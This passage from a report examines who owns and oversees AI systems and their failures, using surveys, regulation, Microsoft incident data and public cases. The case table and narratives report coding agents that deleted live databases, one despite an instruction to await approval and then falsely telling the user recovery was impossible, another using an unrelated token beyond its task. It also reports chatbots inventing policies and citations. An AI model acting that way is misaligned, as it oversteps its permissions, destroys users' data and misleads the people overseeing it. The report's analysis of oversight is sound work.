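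| Schellman | 525 American professionals working with AI, 2026 | Who decides on buying and adopting AI? | CIO or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% |

### Why the answers differ

Almost all of these answers could be true of one company. At the retailer with the refund assistant, the CIO might choose the model supplier, the security team might protect the system from attackers, the privacy team might complete a risk assessment, and the chief executive might set the strategy. A researcher who asked each of them who owned AI could get four different names, and none of the four would necessarily be responsible for a false refund promise.

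The IAPP and McKinsey results are much closer than their headlines suggest, partly because the two surveys group answers differently. IAPP puts privacy at 22% and security at 5%, while McKinsey puts information security first at 21%, in a category that includes cybersecurity, fraud and privacy. Combining IAPP's privacy and security figures gives 27%. Legal, compliance, risk and ethics together make up 28% in IAPP's survey and 30% in McKinsey's, which groups internal audit with ethics.

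The gap in Pearl Meyer's survey is also smaller than it first appears. The 90% of directors chose the C-suite together with its direct reports, but the executives' answers separate those two levels. Together, the two levels account for 54% of executives, so the fair comparison is 90% against 54%, which is still a large disagreement. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the Pearl Meyer report, told Gerut that executives worry less about ownership because "a lot of people actually have something to do with it." In the survey, 45% of directors put clear executive ownership among the three most important factors in being ready for AI, compared with 22% of the C-suite.

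People may also name their own function as the owner. More chief executives than directors said that the chief executive sets AI strategy. But security staff don't seem to have done the same, since only 13% of ISACA's respondents and 14.5% of Acuvity's named the CISO or the security department. People may be quicker to claim strategy, which could bring them credit, than responsibility for harm, but this is only a guess because neither survey breaks down its published answers by job.

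The share of respondents to ISACA's poll who named the board or an executive also varied by region. It was 28% worldwide, but 38% among the 681 respondents in Europe, according to Sims in *Security Matters*, and half in Australia and its neighbors, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*.

Nearly all of these organizations sell something related to the answer, such as security software, audits, training or advice. That may explain why their reports describe ordinary divisions of labor as a crisis, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Proofpoint calls it "particularly striking" that CISOs came fourth, although in many companies the CISO works for the CIO, who came first.

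### Where the 67% figure came from

AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research as finding that 67% of companies give the privacy function the main responsibility for AI governance, but the figure in IAPP's own report is 22%.

IAPP asked respondents whether they were confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% were. The 67% in the report is the share among respondents whose privacy function led AI governance.

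A one-page IAPP graphic shows how the mistake could have happened. It gives the 52% figure, then lists percentages for several groups after the words "This rises to". The 67% figure is for the group "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". A reader who missed the words "This rises to" would take 67% as the share of companies that give privacy teams primary responsibility for AI governance. AdExchanger's sentence uses almost the same words as the graphic's label.

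A misreading is therefore the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain. The article also says that 48% of companies lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals, whereas 32% reported budget constraints in the same IAPP report. AdExchanger may have used newer research. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes a later IAPP survey of more than 600 people, conducted from April to June 2025, which could be the source of either of the article's figures.

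This figure is easy to confuse with one from IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, which says that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance responsibilities. That 68% could include a privacy lawyer who reviews one chatbot a year, even if her company's CIO is in charge of AI. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

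Where privacy teams led AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident their organization could comply with the AI Act, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT led. IAPP infers that privacy or ethics and compliance teams are probably better choices to lead AI governance. That inference is doubtful because respondents answered in spring 2024, before the Act had entered into force, so none of them could have known how well their organization would comply. Privacy staff may also have been rating their own work.

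### Chief AI officers and committees

Some companies have created a new position to lead on AI. According to JD Supra's *The State of AI*, about 38.5% of organizations in a 2026 survey of company leaders had a chief AI officer or an equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier. In most of the others, the chief data officer led on AI.

A chief AI officer does not necessarily own AI behavioral risk. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that companies typically create the job to set strategy, speed up adoption and manage budgets. Someone whose success depends on more employees using AI has a reason to keep a faulty assistant running. BCG found that fewer than 10% of chief executives and fewer than 10% of directors thought a dedicated AI leader should be accountable for strategy.

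In McKinsey's survey, the share of organizations that gave AI-specific roles primary responsibility for governance also rose, from 14% to 17% in a year. Stanford HAI emphasizes this increase, but the share that gave that responsibility to risk and compliance departments rose twice as much, from 13% to 19%. The share for data and analytics teams fell four points. On these figures, companies are more often assigning AI governance to an existing control department than creating a new one.

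Committees are also common, and IAPP found one in 39% of organizations. At Randstad, a recruitment company that contributed a case study to the IAPP report, a working group handles daily operations, a steering committee makes the main decisions about AI, and a separate board advises on ethics. This structure makes sense for a company that uses AI in hiring across many countries, because a procedure that is fair in one country may be unlawful or unwelcome in another.

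A committee is good at deciding what the refund assistant should say on day 31, because that decision needs people from several departments, but it is much worse at switching the assistant off on a Saturday night. BSI cites data on 3,000 companies, of which 40% had board or committee oversight of AI but only 12% had policies for human oversight of AI. If those figures are complete, at least seven in ten companies with board or committee oversight had no such policy.

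Schellman is more worried about giving one executive too much responsibility. It says that in most organizations where the CIO approves AI purchases, the CIO also answers for any failure. That gives the CIO an incentive to judge these purchases low-risk, and nobody is in a position to challenge that judgment. The concern is fair, but the published figures show only who makes the purchasing decisions, not how often the same person also answers for failures.

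Deloitte suggests giving each important use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight, with one of them accountable for the outcome. It also recommends writing down in advance who can approve the system and who can pause it. In its survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion, only 11% considered legal, compliance and risk staff critical to achieving their objectives. A technology chief who chose the owners alone might therefore leave those departments out.

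For the retailer, the business owner would be the manager responsible for returns, the technical owner would come from the product team, and the risk owner might be a compliance manager. Having three owners is sensible for a system that interacts with thousands of customers, but it would be excessive for a tool that summarizes meetings. A small company may also not have three suitable people.

BSI says there is little evidence that any one of these structures consistently outperforms the others or is best at preventing failures. McKinsey reports that organizations that relied on AI governance roles or on internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6 on its four-level scale of responsible AI practices, compared with 1.8 for organizations with no clearly accountable function. However, governance is one of the five parts of the score, so naming an owner probably raises it directly. Only about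 5% of the roughly 500 organizations had no owner, so the lower figure is an average of perhaps 25. The scores also don't measure harm.

### Naming an owner and stopping a system

Far more people know who is responsible for AI harm than know how their company would stop a faulty system. In ISACA's poll, 20% did not know who would be responsible for harm, but 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought longer. KBI.Media adds that 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

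These answers don't prove that 56% of companies would be slow to shut down an AI system. An auditor or privacy lawyer may not know how to do it, even if an engineer at the same company could do it in a minute. ISACA also asked about security incidents, and a company may have a good plan for an attack but none for an assistant that misleads customers. Still, an auditor who has never seen a shutdown plan cannot check whether it works.

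Detection may be even weaker. Only 36% of ISACA's respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% did not know. At the retailer, approving every reply would defeat the purpose of the assistant, but reviewing a sample afterwards would probably find a common mistake. Alerts would not catch the false refund promise, because nothing about it would trigger one.

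McKinsey's two annual surveys show little sign that naming owners has improved how organizations respond to AI incidents. From the first survey to the second, the share of organizations with no designated owner fell from 9% to 5%. But among organizations that had experienced an incident, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share saying it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. Only 8% of organizations reported an incident, or about 40 in the newer survey, so a few answers could account for the change. Organizations may also have rated themselves more strictly or faced harder incidents.

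### What financial regulators found

Regulators can get better evidence than a polling firm because they can question the company itself, rather than whichever employee answers an online survey, and can demand documents. The best evidence from regulators comes from finance.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of AI in British financial services in November 2024. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75% already used AI. Someone was accountable for the AI framework at 84% of firms, and 72% said their executive leaders were accountable for individual uses of AI. But most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies.

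Fewer firms fully understood their AI than had someone accountable for it. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% said they partly understood them, largely because they used models from other companies. An executive who is accountable for a model that nobody in the firm fully understands will find it harder to know when the model is going wrong.

These results are better evidence of who is accountable on paper than the polls are. But they rely on what firms told their regulators, and a firm has good reason not to tell the FCA that nobody is in charge. The law also requires British financial firms to name responsible managers, so firms in other industries are probably less likely to have named someone.

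*Beware the gap*, a review that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published in October 2024, examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. Just over half of the firms had policies that considered fairness to consumers or bias, and even fewer had policies on telling consumers about the use of AI. ASIC found that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls.

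The least prepared firms had not considered the particular risks of AI. Most firms relied on their existing arrangements for managing risk, and the most advanced had a central strategy for AI. ASIC's findings describe the end of 2023, when few of these firms were using generative AI, and 23 firms cannot represent a whole industry. But the review shows why a named executive is not enough, because an executive whose firm has no policy on fairness has no standard for deciding whether a system has behaved badly.

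### What the EU requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan.

The article requires competence and authority but doesn't specify a job title. It expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. A company could choose a recruiter, an engineer or a compliance manager, as long as that person could do the work.

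This comes closer than any of the surveys to joining the parts of ownership. An overseer with competence and authority should be able to detect a failure and act on it, while the organization still answers for the result. The organization must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

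A company could interpret "authority" as power over individual decisions only. Suppose the retailer uses AI to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. A recruiter might have the authority to ignore a ranking and interview someone the system placed last, but not to stop the company from using the system. If she noticed that it kept placing older applicants at the bottom, she could correct her own cases, but the same thing would continue at every other warehouse. The company would need to give someone the power to suspend the system and make sure the recruiter could reach that person.

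Article 26 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and EU governments agreed on amendments that postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to train overseers, but job and loan applicants will wait longer for the protection.

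### Named managers at British banks

British financial law goes further and holds individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area if they can show she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

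The regime names roles, but none of them is specific to AI. At larger firms, the senior manager in charge of operations is usually responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer is responsible for risk controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. So if a bank's AI assistant falsely promised to refund overdraft fees, the bank would have to work out whether this was a failure of technology, risk control or the business that charges the fees.

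Regulators can fine managers personally for failing to oversee a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's CIO, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB's main technology supplier was ready and able to run the new system. The case did not concern AI, but a manager who accepts a model supplier's assurances without checking them could be faulted on similar grounds.

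Personal liability gives a manager a strong reason to ask questions before a launch and record the answers. It could also lead her to delay useful systems or collect paperwork mainly to defend herself. Firms don't yet know exactly how much checking an AI system requires. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

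### American banks and generative AI

American bank regulators used to define responsibility for models in some detail. Their 2011 guidance described independent validation and a "model owner" with ultimate accountability for how the bank used the model and how well it performed. Separate control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict the model's use. The guidance let each bank choose who filled these roles.

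In April 2026 the regulators replaced the earlier model risk guidance with a version that gives banks more discretion and is mainly relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Banks have to manage those systems through their general risk controls. A bank must therefore decide for itself who owns a chatbot that explains credit limits to customers, even though the guidance still covers the statistical model that sets those limits.

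The retailer is in much the same position. Its refund assistant is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the retailer is not a bank. British consumer law makes the business responsible for what the assistant tells customers, but doesn't require it to name a manager, train an overseer or give anyone the power to switch the assistant off.

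## Who found the failures after release

Once an AI system is in use, a failure usually passes through several people before anyone repairs it properly. At the retailer, a customer shows the support desk a false refund promise from the assistant, and the support desk has to report it to the product team. That same afternoon, the team might stop the assistant from answering refund questions. It then has to find out why the assistant made the promise and prevent it from happening again. A company can do one of these steps well and the next badly.

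### Incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services

Microsoft's internal incident tickets give the most detailed account of these steps. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of tickets from June 2020 to February 2024 about services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. They compared these with the same number of tickets about other cloud services:

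| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft withheld the real units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

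A monitor is software that opens a ticket when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. Many of the monitors for AI services were adapted from older ones for other kinds of service. These can detect late answers but not wrong ones, so users often had to report those errors. People also raised fewer false alarms than monitors did for AI services, while monitors were slightly more accurate for other services.

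The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft engineers as well as customers, and Chen and colleagues don't separate the two. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring has probably improved since early 2024, although the researchers knew of no cheap and fully effective way to detect invalid answers.

Getting the ticket to the right team was a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues write that many incidents moved between teams, but their figures are 14.3% for incidents reported by people and about 9% for those reported by monitors. A monitor's ticket usually includes the name of the service that failed, which a customer's screenshot does not. The retailer's support desk would have to guess whether a false promise came from the assistant's instructions, the policy page or the model.

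Mitigating an incident means stopping it from affecting customers, even if the cause hasn't been repaired. This took about 1.7 times as long for AI services as for others (the paper also gives 1.83). The gap remained when the researchers compared incidents of similar severity, or incidents detected in the same way, so the larger share of AI incidents reported by people doesn't fully explain it. Engineers worked faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, though companies are more likely to have guides for familiar problems, which are easier anyway.

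Chen and colleagues examined causes and remedies only in high-severity tickets with a detailed explanation. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration mistakes 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%. Customers' incorrect use and operators' errors caused the rest. Yet engineers mitigated only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They more often improvised (22.4%) or restored an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention.

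Engineers may have fixed more of the bugs than the gap between 21.5% and 7.6% suggests. Writing and releasing new code takes time, so an engineer with customers waiting restores the old version first and may fix the bug the following week. But the fix can lose its urgency once the service is running again. At the retailer, somebody other than the engineer on call should keep the ticket open until the team has found the cause.

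Most of these incidents were infrastructure failures rather than behavioral ones. Half were slow or failing services, and more than a third were failures to deploy a model or other resource. Only 14.5% involved invalid outputs, and some of those also had technical causes, such as a faulty processor, which can make a model produce gibberish.

That percentage would be a poor guide for the retailer, however, because one false refund promise would never count as a high-severity incident at Microsoft. Microsoft wouldn't even have a ticket for it unless someone complained to Microsoft instead of the retailer.

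### Seven public failures

Accounts of individual failures at companies that use or sell AI systems are less systematic, but they show who noticed and who had to answer:

| Failure | Who noticed | Who had the job of checking | Who answered for it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022: chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund rule | The customer | The ruling names nobody | The airline, after a tribunal ruled against it | Airline noted the error so it could update the chatbot |
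| Cursor, April 2025: support bot invented a login policy | Customers | Apparently nobody | A co-founder | Apology, and a search for the bug behind the complaints |
| Replit, July 2025: coding agent deleted a customer's live database | The customer | The customer, whose approval the agent had instructions to await | Replit's chief executive | Separate test and live databases, better recovery |
| Deloitte Australia, July 2025: government report cited nonexistent works | An academic | Trained project staff | Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee | Second review and a corrected report |
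| AWS, December 2025: outage after engineers let a coding agent make changes | Apparently AWS staff | The engineers using the agent | AWS, which blamed user error | Compulsory peer review for access to live systems |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, April 2026: court filing contained AI errors | Opposing lawyers | The firm's own lawyers | A partner | Second review of all its filings in the case |
| PocketOS, April 2026: coding agent deleted the live database | The company itself | Nobody approved the deletion | The founder | Hosting supplier made such deletions reversible |

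In the four cases where an AI system produced false statements, outsiders noticed the failure. In the three cases where an agent damaged something, the people using the agent seem to have noticed, because damage such as a missing database is hard to overlook. A false statement looks much like a true one, so it can go unnoticed until it reaches someone who knows better or loses money because of it.

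Air Canada's case closely resembles the refund example. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied within a week, but the airline did not admit that the chatbot had used "misleading words" until February, three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot.

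Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot but did not decide who inside the airline should have checked its replies against the page they linked to.

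A similar failure at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, unfolded faster and more publicly. Users who kept getting logged out when they changed devices wrote to support, and a reply signed "Sam" said this was a new policy. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), there was no such policy and Sam was a bot. Users shared their experiences on Hacker News and Reddit, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions before the co-founder Michael Truell apologized. The bot's explanation also did damage inside the company, because it made a real software bug look intentional.

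Agents that took destructive actions led to more concrete changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted live data during a freeze on changes, although Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had told it not to proceed without his approval. The agent then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

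PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies, lost its database the following April. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for a password-like token, found one in an unrelated file and used it. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service thirty hours later.

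The volume belonged to Railway, the company's hosting supplier. Railway employee Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave far more access than the job required and that Railway's setup process hadn't made this obvious. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the same command deleted it at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs (Railway, 2026), so one change by the supplier protected all its customers.

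The false statements led mostly to apologies and corrections. A company can delay every deletion without knowing why an agent might attempt one, but a similar safeguard against false statements would require a person to read each sentence first.

### Disputes over the cause

Finding the cause is harder when staff don't record that they used AI. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, Craig Guildford, told British MPs that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a false claim in the force's case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in Birmingham. The claim was about an earlier match against West Ham that never took place.

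Guildford had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Newswav's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* quotes his explanation that he had believed the mistake came from a Google search. He learned otherwise while preparing the force's response to an outside inspection. The Home Secretary said that day that she had lost confidence in him (UnHerd, 2026). Guildford was held responsible for a failure whose cause he had not known, and a record of which tool had produced the claim would have prevented at least his false denials.

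Companies may also have reasons to prefer one explanation of a failure over another. According to The Decoder (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that AWS's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and recreate part of a system. Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", that the same error could have occurred with any tool, and that the outage affected one service in one region.

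Both accounts can be true. An agent chose a destructive action, and a person had given it enough access to carry it out. But how the failure is labeled affects who has to fix what. If the cause was user error, AWS should tighten access, which it did. If the agent's judgment was also at fault, the team that builds Kiro also needs to improve the agent.

Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March 2026 over several website outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but CNBC found that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed incorrect advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon later updated its guidance. The engineer was effectively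 the last check on the tool's advice, but whoever maintained the wiki was probably best placed to prevent the mistake.

### The employee who must approve

Many companies rely on an employee to approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Deloitte Australia had this safeguard, and unusually good documents show how it failed.

The Australian government hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review a computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The department in charge agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyze the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, which looked like clerical tasks. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that everyone on the team had learned to check AI output against the original sources. Their review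 of the output "corrected some errors" but not all.

Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford on a subject outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew "instantaneously" that the book was either an AI invention or a remarkable secret. Rudge alerted the press. In files released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the first notice of the problem is a journalist's question, which an official passed to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day.

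Deloitte ran a second review under its chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the court summary, and maintained that its findings were unaffected. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and demanded back the last installment of the fee, A$97,587. That was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte told the department in a letter that the revised report discloses the agreed use of AI on computer code, but did not mention adding a disclosure about the citations.

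The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had an even stricter policy, which told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Yet The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the firm filed a motion with about 42 inaccuracies. Partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that lawyers had not followed the policy and that the firm's review had also missed the errors. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that many of the corrections fixed wrong page references or misdescribed rulings, while others removed cases that AI appeared to have invented.

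The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught these errors. But according to Law360, its own lawyers had apologized earlier that year for missing invented material in a filing that a lawyer at a partner firm had prepared with AI. Two incidents prove little, but lawyers may well read an opponent's work more suspiciously than a colleague's.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often a reviewer catches a mistake. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

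| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half of the time. The sample was small, and rating a mammogram takes more judgment than comparing a reply with a returns policy. But the drop is large enough that a company should not assume that an expert who signs off has formed an independent opinion.

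Rare errors are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer at the retailer would face the same difficulty if the assistant were right 99% of the time, because she would come to expect the next answer to be right too.

Suppose she has to approve all 10,000 answers a month about late returns, and 1% contain false promises. If she misses 30% of those, 30 customers still receive a false promise. That is a useful reduction from 100, but reviewing the answers at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours a month, and she may well speed up as the queue grows.

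More recent evidence from coding agents also suggests that approval can become a habit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. The figure doesn't measure how many bad requests users approved, because most requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic linked the high rate to approval fatigue and built an automatic check to make some of the decisions.

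The retailer could measure how many false promises its reviewer catches by planting known ones in her queue and blocking any she misses before they reach a customer. If she catches 70 out of 100, her true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Planting errors would also make them less rare, which might keep her more alert. Companies should use a lookup where it can replace judgment. Software could have searched a library catalog for every book cited in Deloitte's report, leaving staff to check whether the real sources supported the argument.

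An approval step must also be able to stop the action. Lemkin told Replit's agent to wait for him, but the instruction was only text, which the agent could disregard. A system that holds a deletion until a person approves it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

### Paying outsiders to look

Software companies have long accepted that outsiders will find some of the flaws in their products. Many pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for anyone who reports a valid security flaw under the company's rules.

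Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of payments for two web browsers:

| Browser | Cost over three years | Rewards paid | Share of publicly listed, repaired flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About $580,000 | 501 | 28% |
| Firefox | About $570,000 | 190 | 24% |

Each program cost about as much as one member of a browser's security team, and the researchers concluded that the programs were good value compared with hiring full-time specialists. But about three-quarters of the repaired flaws were found in other ways, including by the companies' own staff, so the programs added to internal work rather than replacing it.

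Outsiders can also find flaws in public bodies' systems. When the US Department of Defense opened some of its websites to approved hackers for a few weeks in 2016, more than 250 of them submitted reports, and 138 of the flaws they reported were valid, new and eligible for a reward. The exercise cost about $150,000.

However, a bounty without staff to sort the reports has the same problem as unreliable monitors. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. He wrote that fewer than one in 20 of the reports in 2025 had been genuine.

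Bounties are harder to apply to AI behavior. When OpenAI started its program in April 2023, it excluded complaints about what its models wrote, unless they had a security consequence, because such problems are often not separate bugs that a developer can fix.

The retailer could still offer a reward for reporting false promises, since it has a written policy to judge them against. It should pay once for each cause, or somebody could collect 100 rewards for one mistake by rewording the question. Bounty hunters would also mostly try to trick the assistant, so the retailer would learn little about what happens to honest customers. A plainly labeled button for reporting a wrong answer, with a person assigned to read the reports, would reach those customers more directly and probably cost less.

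### Failures that nobody publishes

The seven public failures cannot show how well internal checks work. A failure becomes public only if the checks miss it, someone notices, and that person tells others. When a reviewer at a bank or law firm catches an invented citation before the document is sent out, the firm corrects it and has no reason to announce the error.

This can make an effective check look ineffective. For example, companies might produce 10,000 AI-assisted reports with human review and 500 without, with a serious error in one in ten drafts in each group. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors, 100 bad reports would still get past them, compared with 50 in the unreviewed group. A newspaper reader would see twice as many failures with human review as without it.

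Public cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a book exists, and opposing lawyers have a professional reason to check every case in a filing. Moffatt had a screenshot and was willing to pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. Many people would have given up, and others would never have learned the chatbot was wrong.

Even large companies' failures can stay hidden. The public learned of Amazon's Kiro outage from the *Financial Times* about two months after it happened, and Amazon had received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also described an earlier incident involving Kiro that, according to Gizmodo, nobody outside AWS had noticed because it didn't affect customers. Amazon says the claim of a second AWS event is entirely false, and outsiders can't verify who is right.

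Larger collections do not remove this bias. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, but even a neutral list would omit the agents that ran without incident and the dangerous actions that a guardrail or an employee stopped. Microsoft's tickets are better because they include many failures that never made the news, but they also omit the problems that testers caught before release.

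The retailer can estimate how many failures customers don't report by reading a random sample of all conversations. Suppose staff read 500 of the month's 10,000 conversations about late returns and find five false promises. The best estimate for the month is 100, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230. If only eight customers complained, support staff are probably hearing about fewer than a third of the false promises, and perhaps as few as one in 30.
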